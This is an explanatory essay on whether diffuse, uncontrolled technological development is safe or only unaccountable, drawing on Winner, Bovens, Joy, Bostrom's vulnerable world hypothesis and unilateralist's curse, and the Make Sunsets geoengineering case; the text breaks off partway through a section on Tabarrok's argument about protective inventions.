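# Diffuse, uncontrolled technological development: whether it is safe or merely unaccountable

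## What "uncontrolled" and "unaccountable" mean

In diffuse technological development, many independent actors make new tools, techniques and organisations without needing one another's permission. Most technology has come about this way. Firms, laboratories, governments, hobbyists and customers each make their own decisions, and nobody directs the whole. Under central control, by contrast, one authority can decide which technologies people may develop or use, and can enforce the decision. Some writers think diffuse development protects people, because many separate efforts catch mistakes and keep any single power from ruling. Others think it endangers people, because one actor can do irreversible harm. The question is whether diffuse development is safe, or whether it only leaves nobody accountable when it goes wrong.

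In the 1960s, Skolt Sámi reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland knowingly began to replace their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles, but nobody chose the consequences. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) retells the story from a study by Pertti Pelto. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the region for fishing trips. Herders saw that it would let them finish the annual roundup in one operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people, and the reindeer went wild. The herds then shrank, possibly because the mechanised drives strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and maintain. Many families sold their animals and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became an unequal one.

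### Diffuse, unsteered, unaccountable

People who call such a case uncontrolled may mean any of three things. Development is *diffuse* when many independent actors carry it out, as the manufacturer, the schoolteacher and each herding household did here. It is *unsteered* when no one chooses the total outcome. It is *unaccountable* when no one has to answer for that outcome, though people often also use the word to complain that no one can put the outcome right.

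The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi had all of these properties, which makes them easy to confuse, but other cases have only some of them. Health ministries and the World Health Organization centrally directed the campaigns to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with the insecticide DDT, yet the campaigns produced DDT-resistant mosquitoes that nobody wanted. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) lists that outcome beside antibiotic resistance, which he thinks may be the biggest unintended consequence of technology so far.

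Antibiotic prescribing separates the properties in another way. Physicians prescribe independently, and one who makes a medical error may have to appear before a disciplinary tribunal. But the tribunal looks at that physician's treatment of particular patients. Thousands of prescriptions can each be defensible and together still breed resistant bacteria, and no physician is accountable for that combined effect.

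Unsteered change can also happen over much longer periods. Guive Assadi describes one form of it, an "evolutionary future" that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Robin Hanson describes another, "cultural drift", in which shared norms change and selection no longer keeps them adaptive.

### Accountability and correction

"Accountability" often serves as general praise for decent conduct. The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives the word a narrower sense, so that one can check whether the thing exists in a given case. Accountability, for him, is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a superior. The relation has three stages:

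- The actor has an obligation to inform the forum about its conduct, and to explain and justify it.
- The forum can question the actor, about the facts and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
- The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences: a fine, a veto, a forced resignation, a ruined reputation.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or only reporting and questioning. Bovens includes consequences because an actor who risks nothing is only providing information. The forum need not impose them itself, since an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act.

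By this test, transparency, participation and control do not in themselves amount to accountability. A company that publishes safety reports is transparent, and a forum may need those reports, but publishing them does not give anyone in particular the standing to question the company. Consulting the public before a decision is participation. Orders, subsidies and laws that direct conduct are forms of control. Bovens treats accountability as another form of control, exercised mainly after the fact. Development can therefore lack a controller and still involve a good deal of accountability, and an authority with complete control may answer to nobody.

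Bovens had in mind European public officials, who often have a formal duty to report. A private inventor frequently has no such duty. And when many people contribute to one result, a forum has trouble telling whom to question, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands.

Correction is separate from accountability and means detecting a harmful course and stopping, reversing or repairing it in time. Accountability can help with correction, because officials who expect awkward questions have a reason to look for their own mistakes, and Bovens counts learning among its main purposes. But either can occur without the other. French officials had to appear before criminal courts over blood products contaminated with HIV, but no verdict could undo the infections. The fishing boats of Brittany, an example from the French philosopher Alain, were corrected without accountability. *Are We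 Losing Control?*, by the engineer Edward Lee, quotes Alain's account. Builders copied each boat from an earlier one. A badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it, and the designs improved without any builder having to explain himself. This worked because a bad boat drowned only its own crew and left the rest of the fleet afloat to copy from.

Central and diffuse development can each come with accountability or without it:

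| | Accountable | Unaccountable |
|---|---|---|
| Central | State health officials who answer in court for contaminated blood | A government surveillance system that citizens cannot challenge |
| Diffuse | Physicians who work independently and answer to a tribunal for their errors | Antibiotic resistance that grows out of countless separate prescriptions |

*Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet, 2026) describes how Iran built up digital censorship and surveillance over fifteen years, with technological support from Chinese companies, then used face recognition and internet blackouts to crush protests, with at least 7,000 deaths. According to Arnet, people can be protected from such power because it doesn't exist, because other institutions, such as courts and elections, restrain it, or because its holder chooses not to use it. When protection depends on the holder's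 choice, a government or company is unaccountable even while it behaves well, because nobody else can make it explain itself.

Few technologies fit into just one cell of the table, and even fewer stay in the same cell over time. Many independent developers build digital products, but as Arnet points out, they rent their tools and digital space from a handful of very large companies, so an industry can be diffuse at one level and central at the level below. Research on nuclear fission began in the open literature of university physics and within a few years had become a secret government project.

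### How the dispute developed

In the 1950s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique", by which he meant all the rational and efficient methods in every field of human activity, had become autonomous. It obeyed its own laws, he said, and human autonomy could not survive beside it. Winner took up the idea and used "autonomous technology" as a label for every claim that technology has escaped human control, to find out what truth such claims contain. He thought the claims cast doubt on the ordinary beliefs that people understand what they have made, that they control it, and that a tool is neutral until somebody uses it.

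Winner preferred the term "technological drift" and did not conclude that machines have a will. People develop many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and as the technologies interact, societies change in ways that no one anticipated. When a badly built supertanker breaks up and fouls a beach, the spill results from decades of decisions about the ship, the company and the rules under which it sailed, and hardly anyone on the beach had a part in them. Drift also weakens the usual democratic remedy, in which people organise to defend a common interest, because those whom a new technology will harm often do not find out until the change has taken hold. By then they can ask for little more than compensation.

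Winner also reports an objection by Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms economy, who wrote that people may be captives, "but only of other men". On this view, talk of a runaway weapons system hides the officials who order the weapons and discourages anyone from opposing them. Winner grants that this criticism makes sense, and his own book includes an example that supports it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed unleashed technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects this excuse, which people who held power have an obvious motive to make.

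By the 1990s some writers were recommending what Ellul had feared. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published *Out of Control* in 1994. His models were beehives, ecosystems and markets, in which many parts act on local information without a central plan. Such systems adapt, produce novelty and keep working when parts fail, and Kelly argued that engineers who want these qualities must give up central command. He acknowledged that nobody can then fully predict, understand or direct the result. The biological comparison also makes it easy to overlook harm to individual parts. A hive counts as robust if it survives the loss of many bees, but that standard is less attractive when the parts are herding families.

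The best-known warning against this confidence appeared in *Wired* itself, in April 2000. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons in who can use them. They would require little beyond knowledge, whereas a bomb requires rare materials and protected information. Their products could also copy themselves, so an individual or a small group might cause destruction on a scale that had previously taken a state. Companies were pursuing these technologies for profit with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Joy rejected defensive shields as too slow to build and too dangerous in themselves. He instead proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up certain kinds of research and verifying compliance deep within commercial science. This remedy depends on agreement among a great many actors,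 and the lack of such agreement was the problem he had set out to describe.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) replied that Joy had extrapolated from the technologies and left out the society around them. They argued that technology and society shape each other, and that courts, governments, markets, professional networks and protest movements restrain technological development. Forecasters who ignore these things have a poor record. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium supplies and nuclear-powered cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100.

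Genetically modified food is their example of a brake on technology. In the late 1990s, its advance looked unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Then European campaigners used law and regulation against it, Indian protesters targeted seed companies, and Monsanto had to suspend its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but dealing with the crops it contaminated was costing the firm hundreds of millions.

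The StarLink case is good evidence that a society with no central controller can still make a developer pay. It is weaker evidence against Joy's worst case, because a seed company needs farmers and shops, which can refuse its product, whereas a person who releases a self-copying organism needs no customers. Brown and Duguid look to the material environment for limits on such organisms, and they concede that society's connections don't guarantee anyone a secure future. Social resistance also didn't stop modified crops everywhere, and American farmers now sow modified seed on most of their maize and soya fields.

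Lee takes co-evolution further. For most of a forty-year engineering career, he believed that technology results from deliberate, top-down design, a belief he now calls "digital creationism". He now sees engineers as agents of mutation. The tools, libraries and programming languages they inherit affect the product more than their own decisions do, and the surrounding culture largely determines whether it survives. Lee argues that people are not losing control of technology, because they never had it. They can nudge the process with incentives, penalties and public education, but he doubts that outlawing particular technologies works, and he suspects that breaking up monopolies might make matters worse by speeding up the mutations.

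He also concludes that Facebook's users share responsibility with Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections, and even for the design of the software that made the distortion possible. This may be fair as history. However, it is of little use for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a parliament can summon Zuckerberg but not his users. There may also be moments in an evolutionary process when a particular firm could have decided otherwise, and a forum can ask about those.

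### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to state exactly when a lack of control would be disastrous. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

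The fact that no invention has yet destroyed civilisation is weak evidence that future inventions will be safe. If one major invention in a thousand were that destructive, a civilisation would still have about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of making a thousand major inventions without encountering one.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In the precise version, continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, over 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade. "Technology" covers ideas, ideologies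 and ways of organising as well as machines. The default condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are involved.
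- Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

A thought experiment by Bostrom combines these features. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce, but he imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept that secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stay silent, he would have had to tell them why, and any one of them who thought it worthwhile could have published despite the others' objections, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Once the method was public, a few members of the apocalyptic residual could have destroyed cities, and no police force could have monitored such common materials.

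The default condition differs from diffuse development. A world with very strong preventive policing might leave most inventors free, and a world where every government ran its own laboratories would still lack global governance. The hypothesis is also much more about correction than accountability, since a court could try the person who set off the glass-and-battery bomb but could not undo the city's destruction.

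Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, the arrangement furthest from a world of rival states. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Central control can be much more modest, as when one government governs a technology at home while its neighbours do as they please. A singleton could in principle settle coordination problems between states, but it would have no outside forum to answer to, so any accountability would have to come from courts, voters or assemblies within it.

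Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks the available evidence gives no one good reason to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because a protective technology may close a vulnerability after it has opened, or societies may leave the default condition in time. His paper sets out what the hypothesis would imply for mass surveillance and for a more unipolar world, but he does not claim that the world needs a singleton. He says that other strong considerations, which he does not examine there, must be weighed before drawing any definite policy conclusions.

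## How one actor can undo the caution of all the others

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt and to remind him of home. Australia had virtually no wild rabbits at the time, although many other people could have introduced them. The rabbits multiplied, became the country's most hated pest and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* as an example of a harm that one actor can cause alone.

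The main argument that diffuse development is dangerous is that a single actor can cause irreversible harm. When any one of a thousand people can do so, safety depends on the least careful of them, however cautious the other 999 are.

### Nuclear weapons from glass and a battery

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and asks what a government could do about it. Suppose President Roosevelt believes Szilard's warning and bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Universities have to close their physics departments, and nobody can tell them why. Students and lecturers who lose their work speculate about the reason. Some figure it out, and a few tell their colleagues to impress them. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes the secret. Even if no American reveals it, physicists abroad make the same discovery.

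The government could try to control the materials instead. Civilisation needs metal, but the police could confiscate glass and batteries, and after a few explosions the public might accept the ban. Enforcement would take paid informants, raids on private homes and perhaps execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

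Bostrom assumes in this story that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Someone who could build a hydrogen bomb at home would still struggle to carry hundreds of them to hundreds of cities, so no single person destroys civilisation. The danger therefore depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how much damage it does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one team would be enough. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years, and notes that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

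### Which vulnerabilities need many actors

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a "Type-1" vulnerability and describes three other types:

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Why they act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people among the many with access | Unusual motives, such as hatred or extortion | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Ordinary incentives, such as fear of an enemy's attack | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive |
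| 2b | A great many actors, each doing slight damage | Ordinary incentives, such as money and convenience | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | Whoever first uses the technology | They expect it to do good | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Wider access makes Type 1 worse because it raises the chance that somebody with access wants destruction. Type 2b needs many actors, but no single one matters much. If the world had faced 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C, ordinary drivers and farmers could together have ruined civilisation, and one reckless driver would have made almost no difference.

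A Type 2a vulnerability can arise between just two states. By the mid-1960s both nuclear superpowers could retaliate after an attack, partly because neither could find the other's missile submarines, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Mutual fear could then have started a nuclear war even though no private person had access to a warhead.

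Type 0 is an accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. But in 1954 a test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 that American scientists had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. One government controlled both projects. Bostrom defines Type 0 so that even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead, so central control would prevent it only if it came with better knowledge. The case against diffuse development in particular therefore rests mostly on Type 1 and on the mistakes of well-meaning people.

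### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to show that good intentions are not enough. In the model, N agents each consider the same act. Each wants to go ahead only if the act's true value to everyone, V*, is above zero. Nobody knows V*, so each agent estimates it with a random error that is independent of everyone else's. Let F be the cumulative distribution of these errors, which gives the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount. If the act is in fact harmful, then:

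- the probability that any given agent goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V*);
- the probability that at least one of the N agents goes ahead is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. An agent will act only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes the harmful action rises to about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

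None of these agents is selfish, and their estimates are not biased as a group. As the group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate rises further above the truth, and the agent who made that estimate decides. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all of them had kept it secret. The staff believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. The four governments' silence did not prevent publication, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

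The 97 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent, but experts in one field usually read the same journals and use the same data. If half the variance in each estimate came from a source that all twenty agents shared, the probability would fall to about 65 per cent. However, shared sources can also lead everyone to make the same mistake.

The formula also works for malicious actors, if p is the probability that a person with access will deliberately use the technology for mass harm. Suppose p is one in a million per year. With 1,000 people who have access, the chance of an attack in a given year is 0.1 per cent. With a million people it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is almost certain. When p is this small, the chance of an attack depends on p multiplied by N, the number of people with access, so giving access to a tenth as many people helps about as much as making each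 person a tenth as likely to attack.

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the true probability may change over time. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that people who discuss Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" rarely ask who belongs to it. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises many of these people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, but if he is right, a government that restricts access by repressive means could lower N and raise p.

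### When one success is enough

The same arithmetic can favour diffuse development. If twenty laboratories work independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a vaccine, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. A market economy relies on this effect. Stuart Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that it can be good for society that entrepreneurs keep trying, even if most people are right that a particular entrepreneur's idea is worthless.

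The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished these cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a paper on public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who didn't contribute. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good available was the sum of all the contributions. For a "best-shot" good it is the largest single contribution, and for a "weakest-link" good it is the smallest.

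A vaccine formula, a mathematical proof or a cheap design for a water filter is close to a best-shot good, because everyone can copy the best version. Keeping a pathogen inside laboratories, keeping a dangerous method secret and keeping rabbits out of Australia are weakest-link goods. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions simply add up, which is why Bostrom puts global warming in a type of its own.

One technology can involve both kinds of good. A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half. One successful laboratory might be enough to find a drive that stops mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but every laboratory would have to be careful to keep a badly designed drive out of the wild. Adding laboratories would therefore make both a useful drive and an accidental release more likely.

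People respond to what they expect others to do, so the two cases aren't exact mirror images. In laboratory experiments, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* found, as theory predicts, the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. When one vaccine will serve everyone, each laboratory has a reason to let another pay for it, so twenty potential inventors may make far fewer than twenty attempts. With a weakest-link good, someone who contributes less also lowers their own benefit. This encourages care, but only among people who want the good and understand what threatens it. It doesn't restrain someone like Austin, who thought a few rabbits would do little harm, or a terrorist, who intends harm.

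### Make Sunsets

In solar geoengineering, a small actor has actually gone ahead while others held back. The technique is meant to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Bostrom and colleagues had earlier used it as a hypothetical example, in which nineteen of the twenty most technologically advanced countries decide against releasing the particles and the twentieth releases them anyway.

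In 2022 two American entrepreneurs, Luke Iseman and Andrew Song, founded Make Sunsets and began launching weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, first in Mexico. A Michigan Public report (2024) describes the two men filling balloons from gas tanks at a camper van. Enough gas leaked to make the reporter cough, but the three balloons launched that day reached the stratosphere. The company sells "cooling credits" to pay for its flights. It claims, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, that each gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from about a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

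Make Sunsets has released only tiny quantities. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons. Cohen's *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks* repeats a *Washington Post* figure of just over 240 pounds for one year. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* describes simulations in which meaningful cooling took up to 11 million tons a year, roughly 90 million times the *Post*'s figure. No one has independently shown that Make Sunsets has lowered the Earth's temperature.

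Governments have found Make Sunsets hard to stop. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit outdoor solar geoengineering experiments, and the company moved its launches to Nevada and California. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information about the company's activities and began to examine whether existing law would let the agency stop them. Sulphur dioxide is a regulated air pollutant, but the United States has no federal law specifically on solar geoengineering. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned the practice, and legislators have proposed bans in 34 other states.

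Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) found no public record, as of 2 December 2026, of a federal order shutting down Make Sunsets. The company was still selling credits and had $527,318 in cash, enough for about 13 months. It may well run out of money before any government stops it.

International rules have been slow to develop too. Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* reports that Switzerland tried and failed to persuade the United Nations to regulate geoengineering. In 2026, a UN Environment Programme working paper called solar geoengineering a last resort. In April of that year, the EU called for a moratorium on its deployment, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026).

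Larger companies are now following. Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million, on top of an earlier $15 million. Its co-founder Yanai Yedvab told Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, that he wants governments to have the technology ready if they decide they need it. In April 2026 the company published its own rules for the technology. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *geoengineering the stratosphere*, Make Sunsets has said that others may use its patented method without paying royalties, which increases the number of actors who could go ahead.

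Marcus also describes research projects that public opposition stopped. The Saami people of Scandinavia were among those who opposed SCoPEx, a planned experiment in Sweden, and the organisers abandoned it in 2021. Residents of Alameda, California, quickly stopped a sea-salt spray test in 2024. Local opponents can pressure a university or a city that has a reputation to protect, but they have much less influence over a start-up that can move its balloons to another state. Protest can therefore stop the more accountable projects and leave the less accountable ones running.

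The case shows that one small firm can start something that most governments haven't approved. It is much weaker evidence that such a firm could do great harm. Large-scale cooling would need specialised high-altitude aircraft and regular flights, which governments could detect. The particles fall out of the stratosphere, within six months to three years by the company's estimate, so a government that stopped a small programme could expect its effects to fade, but suddenly stopping a large one could cause rapid warming. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature.

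The unilateralist's curse describes an error only if the act's true value is negative, and informed people disagree about whether that is true of solar geoengineering. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told a New York panel in September 2026 that decades of research had found no "showstopper" risks, according to *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He was speaking of relatively small amounts of geoengineering, balanced between the hemispheres, and he acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance.

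### Remedies short of central control

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good becomes less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to put this into practice, and they don't conclude that a central authority should make these decisions.

Agents can start by sharing their data and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but the agents may not know who the others are, and disagreements often persist even after a full discussion. If they disagree about whether to publish a dangerous discovery, sharing the data may itself cause the harm.

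An agent who can't consult anyone can still consider that being the only one who wants to act may mean they have overestimated the act's value, and set a higher bar. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, with four agents, each should act only on an estimate of at least one standard deviation above zero, assuming that acts are as likely to be good as bad and that errors are as large as the usual differences in value. The chance that someone carries out the harmful act in the earlier example then falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. An equally beneficial act still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time, compared with almost always before. The higher bar seems worthwhile, but setting it requires people to know roughly how many others could act, and to doubt themselves when they feel most certain.

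The last approach is to defer to a group decision while continuing to disagree with it, or in the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues, "comply in action, defy in thought". The choice of group rule matters a great deal. For five agents, and an act whose true value is one standard deviation below or above zero, the model gives these results:

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
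|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | almost 100% |
| One chosen agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | almost 0% | 42% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse. When every agent has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group blocks a beneficial act 58 per cent of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions, though many vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest errors. A rule that lets anyone stop a new technology would therefore prevent harm but also block many benefits. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so it allows harmful acts slightly more often than a veto does but blocks only 3 per cent of beneficial ones.

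Voluntary restraint of this kind has worked at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines. But the microbiologists belonged to one profession and were willing to wait. A vote cannot bind a country that intends to go ahead regardless, or stop malicious actors. National laws may only shift the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country with the most favourable estimate of an act is the most likely to allow it. Make Sunsets found a more permissive country when it left Mexico.

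A majority vote also requires deciding who should vote. If three laboratories can release an organism and two favour doing so, a vote among the three excludes millions of people who may have to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but do not settle it.

Following a principle of conformity might have prevented a good deal of progress. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. The post argues that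 fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of doing anything new already discourage unilateral action enough.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the harmful ones. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries were too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, and that scientists today may be much less deferential. The examples also differ in how much harm a mistake would have done. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have lost some time to handwashing. The historical record supports acting alone when others can undo a mistake, but it gives much less support to releasing something that spreads by itself.

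Armstrong accepts the model but thinks institutions already deal with the curse in much of ordinary life. A chemist who overestimates a new malaria drug does little harm by sending it on, because later trials are meant to find side effects. Armstrong also thinks most cities could afford to start cooling the planet alone, but doubts that any will, because countries have long experience of negotiating over shared problems. He expects the curse to matter most where such checks are missing, as with new technologies, poorly regulated industries and rare but extreme disasters. When chemists put lead into petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way to catch the harm. He has a similar worry about research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, because laboratories review it with procedures built for ordinary experiments.

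### Whether invention resembles an urn

The argument about malicious actors also assumes that a sufficiently cheap and destructive technology exists, and nobody knows whether one does. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls such inventions "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily followed instructions that are nearly impossible to govern and could end humanity or do catastrophic damage. He calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if its institutions stay as they are. He held that view for most of his life but now doubts it, and in his experience many technology enthusiasts assume it without giving a reason.

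Nielsen also notes that no one can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way. Even an invention that killed everyone would not prove that this had been nearly inevitable, and the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. He thinks people can still judge how plausible it is from what they know of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons. But William Leahy, an American admiral with long experience of explosives, insisted the atomic bomb would never go off.

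To show how a danger might stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of thinly coated magnesium grains. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once somebody understood the chemistry, they could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. The example still counters the argument that nature would already have produced any easy catastrophe, because nature tries combinations at random, while a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous one.

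Ćirković thinks the urn is a poor model because it makes invention look like luck. Engineers develop, test and improve each technology from earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possible paths, find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to repairing a car, which seems hopeless if you know only that it has thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together. But a mechanic works on a machine that other people have already built. Ćirković admits that the map would be very hard to draw, but replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. A detailed map would also create the secrecy problem that defeated Szilard in the thought experiment, because a malicious reader could use it to find the dangerous branches.

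Another weakness in the urn image, according to Nielsen, is that a ball has a fixed colour, while a technology's danger depends on what else exists when it appears. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on existing immunity, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with flame-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes.

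## Whether many independent inventors find protections before dangers

Nielsen argues that a technology's danger depends on what else exists when it appears. If so, the order of inventions matters. Supporters of diffuse development expect many independent inventors, working quickly, to have a protection ready when a danger appears or to find one soon afterwards.

### Dispersed knowledge and error correction

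In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave one reason for this confidence. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to leave half empty. No planning office could collect it all in time, but prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know what caused the shortage.

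A central research authority would also have to pick the important projects out of thousands, knowing less about each one than the people working on it. In the 1990s, funders repeatedly rejected Katalin Karikó's proposals for research on messenger RNA. They had no power to forbid the work, and she continued it at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2020, two vaccines against Covid-19 relied on a technique she had developed there with Drew Weissman.

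The philosopher Karl Popper added that nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. He therefore distrusted plans to remake a whole society at once, and preferred small changes that people can check against their expectations and undo. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch applied this reasoning to survival, arguing that every civilisation will meet dangers it did not foresee, so its best protection is the ability to create knowledge quickly, and that societies that suppress criticism keep their mistakes longer.

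People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Popper's method of trial and error therefore works better for introducing a new tax than for releasing an engineered virus. Even if Deutsch is right that the right knowledge could solve any such problem, people might not acquire it in time.

### Dangers and their antidotes

In 2022 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok tried to show that wide and fast development makes protections more likely to arrive in time. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that Bostrom's urn contains black balls, but he assumes that one invention can make another less dangerous. In Bostrom's story about homemade nuclear weapons, the police confiscate batteries. Tabarrok suggests that people could instead put up blast-resistant buildings or live much further apart. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could make bioterrorism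 less dangerous.

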